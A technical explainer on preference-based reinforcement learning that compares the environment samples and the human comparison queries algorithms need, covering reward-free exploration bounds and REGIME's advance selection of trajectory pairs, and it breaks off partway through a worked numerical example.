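# Decoupling comparison queries from environment samples in preference-based reinforcement learning

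## Two separate costs: acting in the environment and asking a person

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a designer writes the reward as a formula. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead looks at two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm infers from many such choices what the agent should do. The approach suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to specify. Researchers have applied it to robots, games and recommender systems and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models.

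Learning this way requires the agent to act in its environment, which produces the recordings, and a person to compare them. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment, from query complexity, the number of calls on a human evaluator. Below, N_env is the number of trajectories (complete recordings) the agent collects, and N_hum is the number of comparisons. Early algorithms with proven guarantees ended every round of acting with a question, so N_hum grew with N_env. Later designs separate the two, aiming to make the amount of human work depend on the complexity of the person's preferences rather than the complexity of the environment.

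### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, in which an agent acts for a fixed number of steps and then starts again. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of its states, actions, horizon, transitions and policies. Preference-based work adds features and hidden weights. A simulated robot that has to cross a cluttered room can illustrate all of these terms.

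| Object | Meaning | Robot example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State s | The situation at one step | The robot's floor tile and heading |
| Action a | What the agent does at that step | Turn left, or step forward |
| Horizon H | The number of steps in an episode | 200 steps, then the simulator resets |
| Transition probabilities P | The chance of each next state, given the state and action | A forward step on the rug slips one time in ten |
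| Policy π | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | Turn away from a chair one tile ahead, otherwise go forward |
| Trajectory τ | The states and actions of one whole episode | The recording of one attempted crossing |
| Features φ(τ) | A list of d known measurements of a trajectory | Distance covered, energy used, number of collisions |
| Reward weights θ | The unknown worth of each feature to the person | One collision cancels ten metres of progress |

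A linear reward model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

r(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), θ⟩ = θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + θ_d φ_d(τ).

The learner knows φ and has to estimate θ. The value V(π) of a policy is the average of r(τ) over the trajectories it produces, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best attainable. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) builds the total reward r(τ) from rewards at single steps. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) also allows features that belong only to the trajectory as a whole, such as whether the robot ever retraced its path. With such features, the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier in the episode.

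Linearity is a weak restriction when the numbers of states |S| and actions |A| are finite, because a linear model with one feature per state-action pair can represent any reward that adds up over steps. But this requires a large d, equal to |S||A|, and the number of questions the learner needs depends on d.

### How much one comparison reveals

People do not always choose the trajectory with the higher reward, particularly when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model describes this noise by making the probability of a choice depend on the difference in total reward:

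Pr(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The link function σ is the logistic curve here. When two trajectories have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

Substituting the linear reward turns the argument of σ into ⟨φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀), θ⟩, so estimating θ is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If both crossings used the same energy, the comparison carries no information about the weight on energy. Comparisons also cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every trajectory, but this is harmless because the constant does not change the ranking of policies.

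How precisely an answer measures θ depends on the slope of the link function. Where the curve is steep, a small change in reward noticeably shifts the odds; where it is flat, widely different weights predict almost the same answer. For the logistic curve the slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and its inverse is

1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x).

This equals 4 when the rewards are equal, about 22 at a difference of 3 and about 150 at a difference of 5. The quantity κ (kappa) is its largest value over the reward differences that can occur. If every total reward lies between 0 and r_max, the difference never exceeds r_max in size, and

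κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max).

Zhan and colleagues print 2r_max in the exponents, but their definition takes the largest value over differences up to r_max, which gives the formula above.

Liu and colleagues express the same fact in terms of information. A comparison contributes σ(1 − σ) times the outer product of the feature difference with itself (the d-by-d matrix of products of its entries). A comparison is therefore most useful when the two trajectories have very different features but it is unclear which one the person will prefer. A fast crossing with many collisions, compared with a slow and careful one, may meet both conditions. A perfect crossing compared with a robot that fell over at once meets only the first, because the preference is obvious. A worst-case bound must hold even when most preferences are obvious, so it is computed as if every comparison were only as informative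 as the least informative one, and this is how κ enters the bound.

### A good final policy or good behaviour throughout

Whether the two costs can come apart depends on what the learner has to achieve. One possible goal is an ε-optimal policy at the end, with no penalty for anything that happened on the way. The other is low regret, where regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. When an algorithm plays two policies in each round in order to compare them, Pacchiano and colleagues charge it the average of the two losses:

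Regret(T) = Σ [V(best) − ½(V(π₁,t) + V(π₂,t))], summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

An algorithm with low regret also yields a good final policy with little extra work. If we pick one of the policies played during learning uniformly at random, its expected shortfall is Regret(T)/T, and by Markov's inequality its shortfall is at most Regret(T)/(Tδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. If regret grows like C√T, on the order of C²/ε² rounds are enough to bring this bound down to ε for any fixed δ. The 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues gives this argument for ordinary rewards, and *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) contains a matching lemma for rounds with two policies.

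A learner can finish with a good policy and still have high regret, which matters for separating the two costs. If only the final policy counts, the robot can explore the whole room before anyone watches a recording, but under regret each of those episodes counts as a loss. Suppose the agent explores for N₀ rounds without regard to reward, then commits to a policy whose shortfall is about c/√N₀. Over T rounds it loses up to N₀·r_max + Tc/√N₀. The best choice of N₀ grows like T^(2/3), and so does the resulting loss, whereas algorithms that mix exploration with good behaviour achieve a loss that grows like √T. Low regret therefore rules out a long initial exploration phase, but the agent can still skip questions whose answers it can predict. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) is among the papers that prove guarantees both for regret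 and for the final policy.

### One round of a coupled algorithm

Pacchiano and colleagues designed their algorithm to minimize regret in a protocol where the learner receives one comparison per round. When the learner does not know the transition probabilities, each round runs as follows.

1. The algorithm fits θ by maximum likelihood to all earlier answers, and estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action in each state led to each next state.
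2. It forms a set of candidate policies. A policy stays in the set if no rival beats it by more than the present uncertainty allows. With high probability the best policy always survives.
3. From this set it selects the two policies whose comparison has the highest uncertainty score.
4. The agent runs each policy once, which yields two trajectories.
5. The person says which trajectory is better.
6. The algorithm adds the new transitions to its counts and the new feature difference to the design matrix, its record of which directions of θ earlier comparisons have measured. Then the next round begins.

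The coupling is harmful because of the score in step 3, which adds two kinds of uncertainty. The first is large when the expected features of the two policies differ in a direction that the design matrix hardly covers, so the person's answer would teach the learner something about θ. The second is a sum, along the path each policy is expected to take, of terms that shrink like one over the square root of the number of earlier visits to a state-action pair. A policy that leads the robot behind the sofa for the first time scores highly on this second part even if the reward for everything it does there is well understood. The agent learns about the floor behind the sofa by driving on it, but the person still has to watch both recordings and give an answer.

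Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extended the scheme beyond small state spaces and linear rewards. Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), estimates the preference probability of a pair directly, by least-squares regression over a general class of functions, and treats the dynamics in a similar way. It then keeps a set of near-optimal policies, plays the pair with the largest combined uncertainty about preferences and dynamics, and receives one comparison per episode. Up to logarithmic factors the regret over K episodes is at most

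√(d_P·H·K·log N_P) + √(d_T·K·log N_T).

Here d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the dynamics class and the preference class. An eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs at which functions in a class can still disagree after nearly agreeing on all earlier inputs. N_P and N_T are covering numbers, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of each class.

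For linear models, Chen and colleagues also prove a regret lower bound of order (d_P + d_T)√K, where d_P and d_T are now the numbers of features. It matches their upper bound up to a factor of √H and logarithmic factors, so there is little room to improve the regret. But the bound is stated in terms of episodes, and the learner receives one answer per episode in this protocol, so the bound does not show that a learner needs all those answers.

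### The part of the bound that needs no person

For finite state and action spaces, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret after T rounds is at most of order

κd√T + H^(3/2)·√(|S||A|dTH) + H|S|·√(|A|dTH),

up to logarithms. Ignoring powers of H, the middle term is never larger than the last, which leaves (κd + |S|√(|A|d))·√T. Dividing by T, setting the result equal to ε and solving for T gives the number of rounds that produces an ε-optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues state it in this form:

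N_env = N_hum = Õ((|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε²).

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the formula also omits the horizon and the bounds on feature and weight sizes. N_env here counts pairs of trajectories, so it differs from the number of trajectories only by a factor of two.

The κ²d² term comes from learning the reward, and the |S|²|A|d term comes from learning the dynamics. Pacchiano and colleagues also analyse the case in which the learner knows the transition probabilities from the start, and their bound for that case contains neither |S| nor |A|, which supports this reading.

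Only the reward term has any business in N_hum. The log-likelihood of everything the learner observes splits into two sums:

Σ log P(next state | state, action) + Σ log Pr(answer | φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀), θ).

The transition probabilities appear only in the first sum and the person's answers only in the second, so once the recordings exist, the answers cannot improve the estimate of how the robot moves. The final result still depends on an accurate model of the dynamics, because the learner uses it to predict which features a new policy will produce. More driving can make that model accurate.

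As an invented example, suppose the room has 1,000 states, the robot has 10 actions, the reward has 10 features and r_max is 3, so that κ is about 22. Then |S|²|A|d is 100 million and κ²d² is about 49,000, a ratio of roughly 2,000. This compares two upper bounds with their constants removed, so it does not predict how many questions a real system would save. The ratio falls to |S|/κ² when there is one feature per state-action pair, and it also shrinks quickly as r_max increases, because κ grows exponentially with r_max.

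P-OMLE, a later algorithm by Wang and colleagues, still couples queries to environment samples. It makes a comparison in every iteration, and its query bound includes a term for the complexity of the dynamics. The query bound of another of their methods has no such term, but they present P-OMLE as an improvement because it reduces the dependence on the complexity of the reward class from cubic to linear. Which bound is smaller depends on whether the environment or the reward is harder to learn.

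### The decoupled order of work

Zhan and colleagues describe the alternative as four steps in sequence.

1. Collect trajectories. The agent acts without any reward signal and records pairs of trajectories for later comparison. This step uses N_env and no human time.
2. Obtain comparisons. People say which trajectory in each pair is better. This step uses N_hum, and the agent does not act.
3. Fit a reward. Maximum likelihood turns the answers into an estimate of θ.
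4. Plan. The learner computes a policy that does well under the estimated reward, either from the dynamics it has already learned or by further practice with the estimated reward in place of the true one.

This makes the first step harder. Before anyone has expressed a preference, the agent must gather enough experience to plan for whatever reward the answers later imply (reward-free exploration), and it must also find pairs of trajectories whose comparison will determine θ. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm REGIME does both. Its bound on N_hum keeps only the reward term, κ²d²/ε², while N_env stays at the level of the coupled algorithm. Wang and colleagues require that the person compare only trajectories the agent has actually produced, since people may find artificial ones hard to judge, so the agent must still act in the environment before it can ask a question.

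The new order also has practical advantages that the number of comparisons doesn't reflect. In the coupled loop, the person waits while the agent acts, and training stops while the person decides. When all pairs are ready in advance, many people can answer at the same time, and engineers can tune the remaining steps without keeping anyone on call. The same recordings can also serve for several rewards if they are all linear in the same features. Zhan and colleagues note that practical systems already worked roughly this way. They cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, and PEBBLE, a preference-based method for simulated robots, where most labelling did not depend on the later steps of training. Those systems had no guarantee that the collected pairs would be enough.

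All of this assumes that human answers are scarcer than environment samples, which is usually true in simulation. A simulator can run day and night on many machines, but a person who judges one pair every ten seconds needs about 2,800 hours for a million pairs. Liu and colleagues add that annotators differ in reliability, so hiring more of them does not increase the information proportionally. Outside simulation, environment samples can be the scarcer input. Chen and colleagues, in the paper that introduced PbOP, observe that a new trajectory on a physical robot can take more time and money than a label, and they study a setting in which people compare several trajectories per episode to get more out of each one. *UBP2* (2026), which proposes a method that learns the reward and the dynamics together from scratch, likewise warns that collecting interactions can be impractical in high-risk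 environments. An algorithm that asks fewer questions by acting more in the environment is therefore poorly suited to a robot that may break itself or hurt someone.

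## Exploring the environment before any reward is known

When the agent explores before anyone has made any comparisons, it has to collect enough experience to predict what every policy would do, because the learner later uses those predictions to calculate which policy to pick. Zhan and colleagues compute the predicted expected features φ̂(π) of each policy π, multiply them by the estimated reward weights and return the policy with the highest result. One bad prediction can lead to the wrong choice. If a robot has never driven behind the sofa, its model may show a clear passage there, and the planner may choose that route because of that error. The data therefore have to cover bad policies well enough for the learner to tell that they are bad.

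### From errors in the dynamics to errors in value

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its modern form: explore for some number of episodes without a reward, then receive any reward at all and return a near-optimal policy for it without acting again. Let V̂ be the value of a policy in the learned model, π* the best policy and π̂ the one the planner returns. The loss splits into three parts:

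V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle part is the planner's inaccuracy, which more computation can reduce. The other two are prediction errors for π* and π̂. Both policies depend on the reward, which is unknown during exploration, so the obvious way to control their errors is to control the error of every policy at once. If the prediction errors and the planner's inaccuracy are each at most ε, the loss is at most 3ε.

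Zhan and colleagues assume a subroutine, which they call a reward-free oracle, that returns a model P̂ of the true dynamics P. With high probability the model must satisfy

E_{π,P} [ ‖P̂_h(·|s,a) − P_h(·|s,a)‖₁ ] ≤ ε′ for every policy π and every step h,

and the same bound for the distribution of the initial state. The norm adds up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all next states; Zhan and colleagues call it the total variation distance. The average runs over the states and actions that π actually meets in the real environment, so the model may be wrong about a tile that no policy can reach.

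To see what ε′ means for values, replace the true dynamics by the learned ones one step at a time. Each replacement changes the predicted value by the error in the next-state probabilities times the reward still to come. That reward lies between 0 and r_max, so one replacement costs at most r_max·ε′. Counting the initial state there are H replacements, and therefore

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ H·r_max·ε′.

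For the robot with 200 steps and r_max = 3, predicting every value to within 0.1 requires an ε′ of 1/6,000 by this bound.

Zhan and colleagues need ε′ ≤ ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)), where B and R bound the sizes of the weights and features and N is the number of comparisons. Exploration takes about |S|²|A|/ε′² episodes. Substituting ε/√d for ε′ gives |S|²|A|d/ε², the dynamics term in their bound on N_env, so the factor of d in that term comes from the √d in the condition on ε′.

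### Learning to reach every state

For finite environments, Jin and colleagues explore by learning to reach each state in turn. (S and A now also stand for the numbers of states and actions.) Some states are so hard to reach that no practical amount of data would cover them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it then with probability at least δ, and they set δ = ε/(2SH²). The rest can go unexplored because there are at most SH combinations of state and step, each has probability below δ, and each can lose at most H in reward, for a total loss of at most ε/2. This threshold is very low. With 1,000 states, 200 steps and ε = 0.1, a state is still significant if the policy most likely to reach it does so once in 800 million episodes.

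The method then runs as follows.

1. For each state s and step h, create an artificial reward that pays 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise. The value of a policy under this reward is its probability of reaching s at that step.
2. Run EULER, an existing algorithm for ordinary rewards, on this artificial reward for N₀ episodes, and keep all the policies it played.
3. Change these policies so that they choose an action uniformly at random once they are in s at step h.
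4. Pool the policies for all states and steps. For N further episodes, draw one from the pool at random, run it and record the trajectory.
5. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state. These frequencies are the model P̂.
6. When a reward arrives, plan in P̂ with any standard method, such as value iteration.

Each draw has a 1/(SH) chance of selecting a policy trained for a given state and step. On average, these policies reach that state at that step at least half as often as the best policy could, and they then choose each action with probability 1/A. So no policy visits a significant state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as the pair appears in the exploration data. This coverage makes the final model accurate enough for every policy.

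Jin and colleagues chose EULER because its average shortfall shrinks with the value of the best policy. Here that value is the probability λ of reaching the state, so the number of practice episodes grows like 1/λ. An error bound that ignored λ would give 1/λ², which is far worse for rare states. The total is

Õ(H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε) episodes,

where the first term pays for recording data in step 4 and the second for learning to reach the states.

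### The price of not knowing the reward

Jin and colleagues also prove that any method with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. In their comparison, SAH²/ε² is enough when the reward is known from the start, so preparing for any reward takes about S times as many episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the increase to the possibility that a reward might depend entirely on a state the agent neglected. That explains why the agent must visit every state, but it accounts for only one of the two factors of S in the lower bound.

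The other comes from the number of states each action can lead to. In the simplest hard case of Jin and colleagues, the agent starts in one state, and each action leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities. If the reward is known, the learner only has to learn each action's average reward, but if the final states may later receive any rewards, it has to learn the probability of reaching each of them under every action. The full proof places about S copies of this case at the bottom of a binary tree and uses rewards that force the agent to travel to any chosen copy.

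A calculation in Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, shows the same gap from the side of the algorithm. Suppose the exploration policy visits the pair (s,a) with probability μ(s,a), so that N episodes yield about Nμ(s,a) visits. For a reward fixed in advance, n visits leave an error of about 1/√n in the average future reward. Leaving out powers of H, the error for a policy that visits the pair with probability p(s,a) is

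Σ p(s,a)/√(N·μ(s,a)) ≤ √( (1/N)·Σ p(s,a)/μ(s,a) ) ≤ √(SA/N).

The last inequality holds for every policy if μ maximizes the sum of log μ(s,a), which strongly penalizes leaving any state-action pair almost unvisited. So N ≈ SA/ε² episodes are enough for one fixed reward. Covering every reward requires estimating all S next-state probabilities for each pair, and their total error after n visits is about √(S/n). The extra factor of √S in the error multiplies the required N by S, giving S²A/ε².

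The 2026 survey estimates that exploring once for all rewards takes fewer samples than learning each task separately when there are more than about S tasks. Exploring for all rewards may still suit a preference learner that serves only one person, as many do, because the learner cannot direct its exploration by a reward it has not yet learned. The bound for the coupled algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues also has an S²A term.

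### Uncertainty as the reward

A robot with a camera has far too many states to visit one by one. A linear Markov decision process assumes that d known features of each state-action pair determine the dynamics as well as the reward:

P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), ν_h(s′)⟩,

where ν_h is unknown. Experience with one pair then carries over to others with similar features. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give an exploration method for this setting that pays the agent for its own uncertainty. In each episode it works as follows.

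1. For each step h, form the matrix Λ_h, the identity plus the outer products φφᵀ of the features met at step h so far. It plays the role for the dynamics that the design matrix plays for the reward weights.
2. Compute the uncertainty bonus u_h(s,a) = min{β·√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a)), H}, with β of order dH up to a logarithmic factor. It is large when the features point in a direction that the data hardly cover.
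3. Use u_h/H as the reward. The division keeps it between 0 and 1.
4. Working backwards from the last step, estimate by least squares how much of this reward the agent can still collect after each action. Add u_h once more, so that the estimate errs on the high side.
5. Run the policy that takes the action with the highest estimate, and record the trajectory.

When the real reward arrives, the planner repeats the regression on the recorded data with that reward in place of u_h/H.

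The proof turns on how much bonus a policy can still collect at the end. Wang, Du and colleagues show that the agent's optimistic estimates of the collectable bonus add up to at most about √(d³H⁴K) over K episodes, or √(d³H⁴/K) per episode. More data can only shrink the bonus, so after exploration no policy can collect more than this amount on average. The bonus reward was u_h divided by H, so the total uncertainty along any policy's path is at most H times as large. That total also bounds, up to a constant, how far the planner's policy can fall short for any linear reward. Setting H·√(d³H⁴/K) equal to ε gives

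K = Õ(d³H⁶/ε²) episodes,

with no dependence on the number of states.

Zhan and colleagues use this exploration in REGIME-lin, the linear version of their algorithm. They observe that the algorithm doesn't need an accurate model of all transitions, because it uses the model only to predict expected features. Each expected feature is the value a policy would have if the reward were that feature at that step. REGIME-lin therefore evaluates every candidate policy on Hd artificial rewards of this kind. Its bound on N_env is Õ((d⁵ log 𝒩 + κ²d²)/ε²), where 𝒩 is the number of policies needed to approximate the whole class. N_hum remains κ²d²/ε².

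Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced the amount of exploration needed to d²H⁵/ε², plus a term that grows only as 1/ε. Their agent sorts feature directions by how often any policy can reach them, and collects less data in the rarer ones. They also proved a lower bound of d²H²/ε² that applies even when the learner knows the reward from the start. So in linear environments, not knowing the reward doesn't worsen the dependence on d, at least in the worst case. This is consistent with the factor of S for finite environments, because a finite environment is a linear one with d = SA, and d² = S²A² already exceeds S²A.

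The assumption about the dynamics is much stronger than the assumption that the reward is linear. Distance, energy and collisions may describe everything a person cares about without determining where the robot goes next. Wang, Du and colleagues prove that exploration can take on the order of 2^H episodes if only the optimal action values are linear in the features. In their example, the agent walks down a binary tree in which a single branch near the bottom leads to the good outcome, and without a reward it cannot tell which branch that is. A simulator that can start from any chosen state removes this difficulty in deterministic environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) extends the bonus to general function classes and gives less weight to noisier observations.

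### The best current rates

From 2020 on, most progress in finite environments concerned the horizon H and the terms that matter at moderate accuracy. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) dropped the separate practice runs for each state and directly reduced the estimation error for any policy under any reward, which lowered the dependence on the horizon from H⁵ to H⁴. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues then reached H³ by using an exploration bonus of 1/n after n visits instead of the earlier 1/√n. In 2026 Ridel and Cohen proved a matching lower bound for dynamics that may change from step to step, so only logarithmic factors remain open in that setting.

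| What the exploration must support | Sufficient episodes | Necessary episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reward, finite environment | H³S²A/ε² (Ménard and colleagues) | H³S²A/ε² (Ridel and Cohen) |
| M fixed rewards, hidden during exploration | H³SA·log M/ε² + H⁴S²A·log M/ε (Ridel and Cohen) | H³SA·min(log M, S)/ε² |
| M rewards known in advance | H³SA·log M/ε² (Chen and Zhang) | H³SA·min(log M, S)/ε² (Chen and Zhang) |
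| Any linear reward, linear environment | d²H⁵/ε² + d^(9/2)H⁶/ε (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | d²H²/ε² (Wagenmaker and colleagues) |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors other than log M. For M hidden rewards, the 1/ε term is the smaller one only when ε is below about 1/(SH), which is 1/200,000 for the robot. An earlier algorithm by Li and colleagues had H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε in place of that term, so its advantage began only at accuracies higher than anyone would need. Ridel and Cohen improved on that algorithm by replacing many separate learning runs with one run over a changing series of artificial rewards, so that data collected early stay useful.

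*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removed the extra term for the case where the learner has the list of M rewards during exploration. The algorithm repeatedly draws a reward from the list and runs a policy that looks good for it under optimistic estimates. It then replays those policies to obtain fresh data and a cautious estimate of each reward's value. It draws a reward more often if the optimistic and cautious estimates of its value still differ widely.

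Chen and Zhang's result suggests that a preference learner could explore in fewer episodes, although they do not study human preferences. If the reward is linear with d weights, a grid of roughly (1/ε)^d candidates contains a close match to the true one, so log M is about d·log(1/ε). The number of episodes then grows as SAd instead of S²A, which is a hundred times fewer for 1,000 states and 10 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Computation is an obstacle, because the algorithm updates a value estimate for every candidate in every episode, and with 10 features a grid with 100 values per weight has 10²⁰ candidates. The algorithm also returns good policies for the candidates, whereas REGIME needs the expected features of every policy when it selects pairs.

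### Why exploring first does not make comparisons few

All these improvements lower N_env but leave N_hum unchanged. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counted the two separately before REGIME, and its bounds show what is missing when the learner assumes no compact form for the reward.

Xu and colleagues note that comparing sample trajectories can favor the policy with the lower average reward. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.01. The first is ten times better on average, but an error-free judge prefers the second in 90% of comparisons. Such preferences can even form a cycle among three policies. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that whenever one policy has a higher value than another from some state, its trajectories win with probability at least ½ plus a constant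 C₀ times the difference in value. They show that this holds if preference probabilities are linear in the reward difference, or if the dynamics are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above ½.

When trajectories are compared under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy with the higher average reward does not always win most comparisons. For example, a policy that earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a higher average reward than one that always earns 0.9, but it wins only about 36% of comparisons between them. REGIME avoids this problem by first estimating the reward weights and then averaging rewards rather than wins.

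Xu and colleagues build on dueling bandits, procedures that find the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons. Their simplest algorithm, PPS, needs a simulator that can start in any state. It works backwards from the last step and runs a dueling bandit in each state. Each option is one action followed by the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. The person compares two of these continuations from the same state.

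PEPS does not use the simulator. It gives the agent an artificial reward for reaching a target state, as Jin and colleagues do, and the dueling bandit chooses the next action each time the agent arrives. Every two arrivals produce one comparison. A two-phase variant, PEPS2, first learns how to reach every state and estimates how often it can do so, then starts requesting comparisons. The agent still acts in the environment between queries, because each answer helps determine which action the bandit tries next.

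| Algorithm | Environment steps | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPS, with a simulator | H³SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
| PEPS, same accuracy in every state | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε | H²SA/ε² |
| PEPS, less accuracy in rarely reached states | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² |
| PEPS2 | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² |

These bounds omit logarithms, count steps instead of episodes, and scale rewards so that no policy's value exceeds 1. The comparison counts for PPS and the first version of PEPS also assume that preferences between policies are consistently ordered; the second version of PEPS needs a further condition of this kind. The version of PEPS that demands the same accuracy in every state uses fewer comparisons than the other by a factor of S/H, but it takes H/ε times as many steps because the agent must make many visits to states it can hardly reach.

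Xu and colleagues compared PEPS with two earlier methods on a 4-by-4 grid and on random environments with 20 states, using answers simulated with a Bradley-Terry model and 32 repetitions. PEPS found better policies in both settings, and on the grid it almost always found the best one when answers were nearly free of noise. The methods had equal budgets of episodes, so the results reveal little about how many comparisons PEPS saves.

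Every comparison count in the table contains a factor of S, even that of PEPS2, which explores first. The dueling bandit starts over in each state, so the learner can't use comparisons from one state in another. Xu and colleagues note a lower bound of order SA/ε² comparisons for this general setting, so a better exploration method could not remove this dependence on S. REGIME removes it by assuming d shared features. With one feature per state-action pair, its bound becomes κ²S²A²/ε², which is quadratic in S, like the comparison counts of PEPS2 and the second version of PEPS.

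Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, also separate exploration from human feedback, but use a different kind of answer. Their agent first explores with an uncertainty bonus, much like the unsupervised pre-training common in deep reinforcement learning. A person then labels selected state-action pairs from the recordings as good or bad. The number of labels depends on the complexity of the class of possible answer models, not on the complexity of the environment. In both designs, an answer about the carpet can also settle a question about the kitchen floor if the learner asks about recordings that differ in the relevant features.

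## Choosing trajectory pairs before any answer is seen

Once the agent has explored, the learner can predict the average features of any policy, but it needs comparisons to learn how people value those features. REGIME, which Zhan and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, chooses all of its comparisons before a person answers any of them. This works because the reward is linear in the features, so the feature differences determine which combinations of weights the comparisons measure, whatever the answers are. Statisticians call this planning experimental design.

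Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already suggested the selection rule for a simpler problem, in which a system sees a prompt and picks one response. They remarked that a learner whose only goal is to explore should compare the two responses whose difference in features is least covered by past data. REGIME applies this rule to whole policies, in an environment whose dynamics the agent has to learn first.

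### REGIME step by step

To apply the rule, REGIME measures how well earlier comparisons cover a feature difference x using the norm ‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the design matrix. The norm is large if x points in a direction that few comparisons have measured. In ordinary linear regression, its square would be proportional to the variance of the predicted reward difference.

1. Explore without a reward until the model P̂ reaches accuracy ε′. Use the model to predict the expected features φ̂(π) of every policy π in a class Π.
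2. Set the design matrix to Σ₁ = λI, where λ is a positive constant.
3. Find the two policies in Π that maximize ‖φ̂(π⁰) − φ̂(π¹)‖ in the norm of Σ_n⁻¹. Call their predicted feature difference x_n.
4. Set Σ_{n+1} = Σ_n + x_n x_nᵀ, and return to step 3 until there are N pairs of policies.
5. Run both policies of each pair once and record the trajectories.
6. Send all N pairs of trajectories to people, who say which one in each pair is better.
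7. Fit the weights θ̂ to the answers by maximum likelihood.
8. Return the policy in Π with the highest predicted reward ⟨φ̂(π), θ̂⟩.

The agent acts only in steps 1 and 5, and people work only in step 6. Steps 3 and 4 require only computation, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that searching over pairs of policies is intractable in general.

The pair that earlier comparisons cover worst also increases the determinant of the design matrix most, because adding x_n multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖x_n‖²_{Σ_n⁻¹}. The determinant is a classical design criterion, and Liu and colleagues group REGIME with other methods that choose a whole batch of comparisons by such a criterion. Earlier designs for preference data mostly aimed at an accurate model of preferences or rewards. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead applies experimental design to language models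 with a criterion tied directly to how well the final policy performs. REGIME's criterion measures uncertainty about the reward, but only along differences between policies the agent could follow.

Pacchiano and colleagues use the same norm to select pairs when the dynamics are known, but they search only among policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. REGIME selects pairs before it has any answers, so it has to search the whole policy class. People may therefore be asked to compare two bad policies. This doesn't worsen the rate in the worst case, since the reward term is κ²d²/ε² for both algorithms.

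### Three selection steps in numbers

Suppose a robot's reward depends on two features, the distance it covers (in tens of metres) and the number of collisions. The class contains three policies. One stays put and has average features (0, 0), one crosses carefully and has (3, 0), and one crosses carelessly and has (3, 2). With λ = 1, the squared norms of the three pairwise differences change as follows.

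| Stage | Stay put or careful: (3, 0) | Stay put or careless: (3, 2) | Careful or careless: (0, 2) | Determinant of Σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first choice | 9 | **13** | 4 | 1 |
| Before the second choice | **3.21** | 0.93 | 2.86 | 14 |
| Before the third choice | 0.76 | 0.83 | **1.29** | 59 |
| After the third choice | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 135 |

The design matrix Σ starts as the identity, so the squared norm equals the squared length, and REGIME selects the longest difference, (3, 2). Σ then has rows (10, 6) and (6, 5). Its inverse is 1/14 times the matrix with rows (5, −6) and (−6, 10), so the squared norm of (3, 0) is 9 × 5/14 = 3.21. This is now the largest value, so REGIME next selects the pair in which one trajectory stays put and the other crosses carefully.

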